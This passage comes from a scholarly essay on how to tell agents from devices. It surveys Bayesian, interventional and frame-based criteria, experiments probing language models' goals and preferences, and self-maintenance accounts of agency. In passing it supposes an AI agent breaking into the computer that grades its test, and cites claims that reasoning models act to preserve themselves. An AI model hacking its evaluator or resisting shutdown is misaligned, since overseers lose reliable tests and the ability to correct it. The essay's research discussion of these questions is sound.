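If the observer started with odds of 1 to 100 on the agent hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies them by this figure, giving about 3.6 to 1 in its favour. If the robot had taken one wrong turn, the evidence would have favoured agency by only about 40 to 1, and she should still have thought the robot was probably a device.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose that the charger hums and that a device could turn towards the louder side, with the same rate of mistakes. This device also gives each correct turn a probability of 0.9, so the advantage of the agent hypothesis disappears. A careful observer would consider both kinds of device. If she puts a weight *w* on the sound-following device and 1 − *w* on the device that ignores the charger, then after *n* correct turns the evidence favours the agent hypothesis by:

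0.9ⁿ / (*w* × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − *w*) × 0.5ⁿ)

With *w* at one in ten, ten correct turns favour agency by just under 10 to 1 instead of 357 to 1. As *n* grows, this ratio approaches 1/*w*, so even a thousand more correct turns would not take it above 10 to 1. She would learn more by changing the experiment, either by silencing the charger or by building a maze in which the louder branch was a dead end. In that maze, a robot that followed the sound would go the wrong way, while one that knew the layout and wanted to reach the charger would take the longer route.

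Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons. Each device hypothesis is one of about 10¹⁴ rules that determine the triangle's next move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. Both kinds of hypothesis allow for mistakes, and agents and devices start with equal odds. The table gives some of the results as odds.

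| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reaction to walls would probably not lead there, whereas a simple rule can explain a short, direct trip fairly well. The random movement shows a weakness of the method. The observer has to divide her confidence between two hypotheses that both fit it poorly, and the device hypothesis gets 92 per cent only because it fits better than the other.

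In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed direction and went to another. The device hypothesis explains this better if the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, but the agent hypothesis explains it much better if she allows an occasional change of mind. The method therefore compares a particular set of agents with a particular set of devices. A robot that had memorised a complicated route to a balloon might look like an agent here because none of the devices has a memory.

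Instead of choosing the devices by hand, we can include every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. But some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so they are agents under another description. If such a program is *k* bits longer than the agent description, no amount of behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis by more than about 2ᵏ to 1, for the same reason that the robot's odds could not exceed 1/*w*. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well, which makes it harder to describe an agent as a device. They warn that this penalty could make almost everything look like an agent, and suggest counting the length of a goal twice to compensate.

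They agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They disagree with List about game-playing programs. One part of the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so they say there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it. But McCarthy required an agent to compare the consequences of its actions, which this part of AlphaGo does not do. A short description in terms of goals is not good evidence that a system deliberates.

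### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer could mistake it for something that aims to stop the flow. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

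Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it tries to go left.

An experimenter now changes the setting and gives the mouse enough trials to notice the change. If she moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. If she leaves the cheese on the right but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for, it should also start going left, because it will then probably slide to the right. A mouse that merely had a habit of turning right would keep turning right in both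 cases.

She can also find out which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. If she makes the cheese arrive equally often wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn experiments like these into a procedure for identifying which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer if certain assumptions hold, including that every agent always chooses the best available policy, which real animals often don't do. The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

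Psychologists ran similar experiments on animals much earlier. By this criterion, Hammond's lever-pressing rats adapted and Hershberger's "looking-glass" chicks did not. Allen and Bekoff's objection applies here too, because the chicks may not have learned what had changed. Kenton and colleagues address this by requiring the system to be aware of the change. That is easy to arrange for a person, who can be told, but it is much harder to know what would count as making a bacterium aware.

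The thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, they say that a program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning is generally not an agent, though its training process is. On this view, simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

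It is harder to say whether a chess program can adapt. If the players agree that the first to be checkmated wins, the program will keep trying to avoid checkmate. If a programmer then edits its stored rules, the same search will find different moves. The program has adapted if the edit only gave it information about the change, but not if the edit made it a new program. A language-model agent can sometimes adapt without being edited. If a command that used to save a file now deletes it, the agent may read a warning and use another command, even though its underlying model has not changed.

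The criterion can also reveal influence that a designer did not intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers built that model from data on how past users reacted, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. By this criterion, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it aims at predicted clicks and not real ones.

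### Choosing a frame

In all these tests, the investigator has to decide what to count as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no such decision is forced on her, and that agency exists only relative to a set of choices that they call a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that each of these properties depends on a choice:

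- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. But whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
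- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts. It doesn't if only a change in the rule counts.

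Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure for finding agents to a common type of learning program, in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts how well they will turn out. In a detailed model of the program, the procedure finds two agents, because the actor's goal is a high rating from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. A coarser model of the same program is also accurate but contains only one agent.

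Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples do. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but neither figure is arbitrary, and physicists have exact rules for converting one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they say they have not yet defined reference frames rigorously or proved their claim.

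Some frames are also worse than others. The method of Orseau and colleagues gives a reason to dismiss the rock's supposed goal, since adding "it wants to reach the bottom" to the laws of motion does not improve predictions. The same goes for the broken thermostat, because "it always gives the same output" is as short as any description of a goal. An investigator who picks one principle and applies it to every system can still get results she did not choose.

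Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness might serve as such a principle, as it did for Dennett. But what is useful depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer repairing the heating doesn't need to consider the thermostat's designers, but someone explaining why it keeps the room at 20 degrees rather than 40 does. The same applies to a language-model agent. The agent could be the model alone, the model with its memory and tools, or the whole arrangement including the user who wrote the instructions. An experiment that finds a goal in one of these has not necessarily found it in the others.

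## Language-model agents: testing for stable goals and preferences

Engineers usually count a language model, its tools and its memory together as one agent. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, an engineer writes a program that sends it a task, a record of what has happened and a list of available actions. The model outputs the name of an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the program stops.

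Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built an agent like this that could move between virtual rooms and read letters. Before each decision, the program sent the model a written history of up to 100 recent actions, which was its only memory of earlier decisions.

In this engineering sense, "agent" describes how the software is arranged. A program that picked actions from the list at random could replace the model in the loop. It would have the same tools and memory but no goals, so the label doesn't settle whether the system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

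### Training history or present abilities

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some artificial systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. These systems learn by reinforcement, so they try actions, receive scores and become more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Their outputs affect what happens to them next, and they produce those outputs because similar ones served a goal in the past. Butlin thinks systems that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

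Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. Its predictions during this training do not affect the text it receives next, so it does not interact with anything in the way Butlin's condition seems to require. Many developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model give better answers or complete tasks. By Butlin's criterion, the case for calling a language-model agent an agent depends mainly on this later training, and much less on the loop around the model.

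In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung rates a system on five dimensions rather than simply judging whether it is an agent. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A thermostat affects the world directly without planning, and a chess program would do well on planning but has little direct effect on the world. A language-model agent that can run code and send emails does fairly well on both, though it has limited autonomy if it works only on request.

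If two models behaved identically but only one had learned from the results of its actions, that one could be an agent by Butlin's criterion while the other was not. The two would presumably have much the same profile on Dung's account, because it concerns what a system can do now. Dung's account is easier to turn into experiments, and researchers have concentrated on the first item in the profile, goal-directedness.

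### Trying hard at a given goal

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

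Suppose a model has to build tall towers. Picking blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 18, and it reaches 17. Its score is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 centimetres that its abilities could add to the random average. A less able model could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its own abilities allowed.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a text world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were unreliable, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. If one block is 8 centimetres tall and another 8.5, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this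 to about 4 per cent.

Everitt and colleagues also gave each model the measuring task on its own to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured just as well during the larger task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only a first step. In a harder task that also involved planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before continuing.

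Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability in the tasks that involved measuring. Both did very well when they knew the heights and had to build two towers as equal in height as possible, even though a fifth of their actions could fail at random. The models ranked in roughly the same order in every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

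The formula measures how fully a system pursues a goal that the experimenter has already attributed to it, so a high score is not by itself evidence of agency. A thermostat and a chess program might both score close to 1 at their own tasks, because the thermostat uses its full capacity to keep a room at its set temperature and the chess program uses its full search on every move.

A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to answer briefly or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. People similarly balance a task against saving their energy. A model that stopped measuring early may therefore have had two aims. If free agents are moved by many motives, as some compatibilists hold, a low score of this kind could even count in the model's favour.

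The experiment left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks, so current models may score differently.

### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they had stated in the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had told the models to have. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

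They then checked whether a single ranking could explain the answers. Their statistical model assumes that the value a language model places on an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

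This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences assigned at random would form a cycle a quarter of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

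The rankings also contained preferences that the models might deny if asked directly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan.

These results show that the larger models were not answering at random, but they are weaker evidence that the models have motives. A car dealer could rank 500 cars by price without wanting any of them, and her ranking would contain no cycles. The models also never received what they chose, so their choices had no consequences for them. As with the robot that had three needs, consistent choices do not show how many motives produced them.

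### Paying for a preference

Researchers often test how strongly an animal prefers something by attaching a penalty to it. For example, it takes a weaker electric shock to make a hermit crab leave a poor shell than a good one. In 2024, Geoff Keeling and colleagues adapted this idea to language models, using penalties that existed only in the wording of the prompt. The models played a game in which they tried to score points. In some versions, the prompt said that the highest-scoring option would also bring pain of a certain intensity. In others, it said that a lower-scoring option would bring pleasure.

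Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made at least one trade-off. They mostly went for points until the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold, then mostly switched to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. But the game only described pain, and a model could have learned from almost any story in its training text that severe pain matters more than points, then followed that pattern without minding pain.

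Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said they liked with what they did. They first asked three of Anthropic's models what they would like to talk about, using three differently worded questions 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, especially when asked what they would *most* like to discuss. The researchers then had each model control an agent that moved between four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room's letters covered the model's stated interests, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The agent previewed all the letters before it began.

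In some sessions, the agent could explore freely. In others, entering the room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins, and entering the room with the criticism cost 2. In a third set, the agent earned 20 coins each time it entered the criticism room and 2 each time it entered the favourite room. The table shows the average number of letters two of the models read per session.

| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
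|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free exploration | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, favourite room cost most | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, criticism room paid most | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free exploration | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, favourite room cost most | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism room paid most | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read more about its favourite topics than about anything else in all three conditions, though the difference almost disappeared when criticism paid better. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when exploring freely but gave it up for coins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference even when exploring freely. Only 26 per cent of the letters it read were about its stated interests, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance with four rooms.

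The effect of the coins is hard to interpret because the researchers never said what the coins were for. They also charged or paid the agent for entering a room, not for reading the letters. Some agents went in and out of the best-paid room without opening a letter, and Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have almost eliminated visits to the favourite room, so the remaining visits suggest a strong preference. That argument works only if the agent had a better use for its coins. In a future version, researchers could let the agent spend coins on extra time in its favourite room, then announce that the coins had become worthless. As in the devaluation test, an agent that wanted coins for what they bought should stop collecting them at once.

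In one session, Opus 4 told itself to stop visiting rooms, writing that it needed to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins". It later entered a room but read no letters there and returned to the hallway. This self-restraint resembles that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants not to act on his desire for the drug. But it occurred in only one of the ten sessions in which rooms paid coins, and the training text contains many accounts of people resisting temptation.

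Tagliabue and Dung reason that if several independent measures agree, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. But a model's statements and its choices of room may not be independent. If its training made it likely to produce text about consciousness, it might both name consciousness as an interest and choose to read letters about it, without caring about consciousness or the letters. The agreement is therefore better evidence of a stable tendency than of a preference.

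### When the wording changes

A preference should also survive a change of wording. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tested only whether a language model would change its judgements. Porter gave the model moral dilemmas, then added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure. If the model revised its judgement, Porter counted this as evidence of compatibilist free will, because the model was responding to reasons. The hypothesis would have failed if the model's decisions had stayed the same. This test is too easy to pass, since a model may also change its answer for no good reason. To show that a model responds to reasons, an investigator has to find that its choices change when the reasons change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

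Tagliabue and Dung's second experiment suggests that some models would fail the second half of this test. They gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about psychological well-being, scored from 42 to 294, and asked each item in a separate conversation. They then repeated it with small additions to the prompt. Opus 4's average score rose from 178 to 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate an unrelated dialogue for publication in a newspaper.

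Within each version of the prompt, the models answered fairly consistently across items, although they could not see their earlier answers. Changing the prompt seems to have shifted the models from one coherent self-description to another. The questionnaire therefore does not measure a stable level of well-being, if the models have one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in opinions. They asked five models 180 questions from international surveys, each with four possible answers on a scale. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys, and about a third of the distance between neighboring answers.

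The comparison with countries makes the effect sound larger than it is. National averages usually differ much less than individual people's opinions do, so a shift larger than the gap between countries could still be small compared with the differences between individuals. The comparison also doesn't show whether a person would have been steadier with the answers reversed.

Mazeika and colleagues ran similar checks, with more reassuring results. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing mistakes, relabelled the options and placed questions in the middle of long software records. The rankings produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated. The two sets of findings are compatible because a correlation measures only whether outcomes keep their relative positions. If a new format raised every answer by the same large amount, the correlation would still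 be perfect, but Khan and colleagues would record a large shift.

The order of the options still affected some choices made by the models Mazeika and colleagues tested. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" regardless of which outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". The researchers interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow a tie. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns these answers into ties, made the rankings fit the choices much better. Larger models showed the effect less often.

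Khan and colleagues gave a model the option of saying that it was indifferent, and found that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate. This weakens the claim about how models value lives in different countries. Someone who thought all lives equally valuable, but repeatedly had to choose between countries, might lean slightly towards one. Her choices would then produce a ranking that misrepresented her view.

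People's choices depend on wording too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safer programme was chosen by 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as letting 400 die. This result is not usually taken to show that the participants had no preferences about life and death, so sensitivity to wording alone cannot show that a language model has no preferences.

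This reply supports the possibility that models have preferences, but it doesn't show which of their answers express them. People also have some preferences that hardly any wording could change. A very thirsty man will take water whether the label says "90 per cent pure" or "10 per cent impure". Researchers could look for similar cases in language models by trying to reverse each preference with new wording and recording which ones don't change.

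### Playing a character

A language model might express the same preference however a question is worded, and the preference might still not be its own. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a language model as playing characters. The preference could then belong to a character, as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet rather than to the actor playing him.

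In one example, a language model playing twenty questions claims to be thinking of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then returns to the same point in the conversation and asks again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had really chosen an object would name the same one both times. The model can therefore appear to have chosen an object without having done so, and it might appear to have a goal in the same way.

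Mazeika and colleagues provide some indirect support for this objection. They asked a language model to choose as various American politicians would. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The model could evidently produce quite different preferences on request. The preferences it shows without such a request might belong to another character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

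Tagliabue and Dung reply that if models were only playing roles, one might expect them to behave incoherently, since they would adopt different roles in different conversations. They say their results challenge some versions of the role-play view, but concede that the results could be compatible with other versions. A model that played the same character every time would look just as consistent as one with preferences of its own.

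A better reply questions the comparison with an actor. Hamlet's wish for revenge is not the actor's, because the actor has other wishes, such as getting home after the show, and will not really kill anyone to satisfy Hamlet. A language-model agent may have no wishes apart from its character's, and if the character wants to delete a file and the agent has the right tools, the agent really deletes it. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would call a state that guides action in this way a goal.

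Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes this functionalist view but does not think it implies that current models are free. She argues that reasoning models which act to preserve themselves and respond at least weakly to reasons are "emergent agents", but that they would also need continuity over time and a stable personality to act freely. The questionnaire results suggest that some models lacked a stable personality, at least in how they described themselves.

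Investigators could test for a model's own preferences by having it play many characters. If the same leaning appeared in all of them, including those who should have the opposite one, it would be hard to attribute to any single character. The leaning could still be only a habit, so investigators would also have to check whether the model adapted its behaviour to satisfy it.

Explaining behaviour by goals can be useful even if nobody has settled whose goals they are. Suppose an agent breaks into the computer that marks its test. It may want to steal the answers or to find out how the marking works. An agent that wanted only the answers should lose interest in the computer once it had them, while one that wanted to understand the marking should keep investigating. Knowing which explanation was right could help engineers prevent another break-in, even if the agent was only playing a character.

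### Reading a map inside the model

Evidence from inside a model may change an investigator's verdict on its behaviour. If an agent keeps failing to reach a target, but its internal states represent the target in the wrong place and it goes there, it was probably pursuing the target with a mistaken belief. If another agent always succeeds, but nothing inside it represents where the target is, it may only have learned to follow walls.

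Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. OpenAI published the model's parameters, so outsiders can examine its internal states. The model received a text map of a square grid and moved one step at a time towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and some were mazes.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest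 it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network used to look for information in a model's internal states. The probe classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

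Arghal and colleagues used this map to check whether the model's mistakes fit its internal picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. The figure was 88 per cent for grids with few walls and 37 per cent for mazes. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

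Some of this agreement may be luck. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of fitting a mistaken map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map, 87 per cent against 82.5. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, it should have fitted the moves better than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues answer that the probe's output is imprecise, and that they had reduced it to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the map explained more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

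The probe's success shows that the model's internal states contain information about the grid, but the model might not use that information in the form the probe recovers. An experimenter could test this by altering the internal map so that the goal appeared somewhere else, then checking whether the model went there. The researchers made a preliminary attempt by copying in internal states from runs in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer of the network at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. Changing every layer at once at the words describing the grid did alter the model's choices, but this is close to giving the model a different grid to read. The researchers therefore leave open whether the map causes the model's moves.

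Sekatskaya cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who report a causal link of this kind in other models. In her account, these models handle routine language locally but pass complex problems through a shared internal workspace, and its contents affect their plans before they write anything. This would be evidence that such models compare possibilities internally, as McCarthy required of a system with free will. It would not show what goals they have, because a model could use the same workspace to pursue a goal of its own, carry out a user's instructions or work out what a character would do next.

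## Living cells and robots: whether agents must maintain themselves

Some philosophers and biologists would deny that a language model is an agent even if investigators found stable goals inside it. They hold that an agent has to produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does, and that its goals have to come from what it needs to keep existing. On this view, behaviour cannot show whether a system is an agent, because two systems might behave alike even though only one of them maintains itself.

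### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, looked at definitions of agency from several fields and found that most relied on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. The definitions agreed that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. The three researchers turned this into three conditions:

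1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings and does not need an observer to do so.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system, not its surroundings, is the source of the interaction between them.
3. **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction according to norms that its own organisation sets, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for similar reasons. Someone has bolted the parts together, and the whole does something its designer finds useful. They argue that an agent can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is an agent too and would need another observer, and so on for ever. This argument shows that some agents must define their own boundaries, but not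 that all of them must, since an engineer who defines her own boundary could also define a robot's.

They propose to find the agent's boundary by looking for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would die down without the others. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps certain chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals make the membrane. This may answer Abel and colleagues, who argued that an investigator has to choose where an agent ends.

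Being the source of an interaction does not mean supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, but gliding is still something it does. Nor can statistics always identify the source. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the drop. The diver differs because she changed the conditions of her own interaction with her surroundings by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations, where *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact:

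d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment affect each other. The third works in one direction only. For a limited time, the agent's state changes one of the conditions, such as whether the diver has solid ground under her feet. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the environment's state, so the distinction still depends on an observer, which they wanted to avoid.

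The norms distinguish an action from a spasm. A bacterium can fail to find food, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Interaction serves its own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
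| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is about a particular interaction. The kitten is the agent when it chases a piece of string, but not when its mother warms it. The definition therefore covers both problems that Wong separated: whether a system can act at all, and which of its movements are actions.

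### A bacterium and a charging robot

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away, and it gradually gets closer. It detects only whether the concentration has changed and has no map of where the sugar is.

A bacterium's metabolism uses sugar to rebuild the cell, including the membrane and the rotating filaments it swims with. Swimming towards sugar therefore helps the bacterium maintain itself. Nobody has to decide that sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, because sugar keeps the cell going and poison breaks it down.

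But a bacterium's swimming may be only loosely connected to its needs. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Its sensors evidently respond to the chemical rather than its benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to classify useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. If *E. coli* keeps swimming towards a chemical that does it no good, it resembles the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever after devaluation.

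A robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent controls its own movements, so it plausibly meets the asymmetry condition. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, it fails the other two. A factory made its parts, and they stay in one piece whether or not the robot does anything. If it never reaches the charger, it stops, and someone can start it again a year later, whereas a starving *E. coli* cell eventually breaks down. The designers also chose the 20 per cent threshold, and a flat battery is a failure because they want a working robot.

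The robot may come closer to meeting the definition than this suggests. Driving gets it to the charger and charging lets it drive, so neither would continue for long without the other. On a literal reading of the definition, these are mutually dependent processes that the robot's own behaviour keeps going. Barandiaran and colleagues can't object that driving and charging are not metabolism, because they allow the network to consist of other things, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits. They must either accept the robot as a very slight agent or say how much of itself an agent has to produce.

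The thermostat and the chess program have even less at stake, because a thermostat works just as well in a freezing room and losing every game does not harm a chess program.

### Farnsworth's requirements for free will

The biologist Keith Farnsworth makes self-production a condition of free will as well. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, sets out these requirements:

- There is a self to do the choosing.
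- More than one option has some probability of happening.
- The system has an internal way of choosing between the options, and it is not merely random.
- The system has at least two nested levels of choice and goal.
- It can carry out its choice in physical reality.

According to Farnsworth, a system must be a "Kantian whole" to have a self. The term refers to Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another. Farnsworth says the main obstacle to free will in present robots is that they are not Kantian wholes. Living organisms are the only systems known to meet all his requirements for free will, which include the ability to learn but not consciousness. Even quite simple organisms may qualify. A bacterium that could not learn would lack free will on his account, though it could be an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account.

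An engineer could probably meet every requirement except the first with a modest robot. The robot might choose between recharging and exploring, then choose a route that serves that goal, with a small random element to keep the other options possible. Farnsworth's case against robots therefore depends on the premise that only something that produces itself has a self. One reason to accept this is that without a self, it is unclear who is making the choice. But on List's account, for instance, a choice belongs to whatever system has the beliefs and goals that control it, and that system could be manufactured.

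### Language models and the charge of mimicry

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it writes helps to produce the model. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself or the hardware, which would work the same way whatever program it was running.

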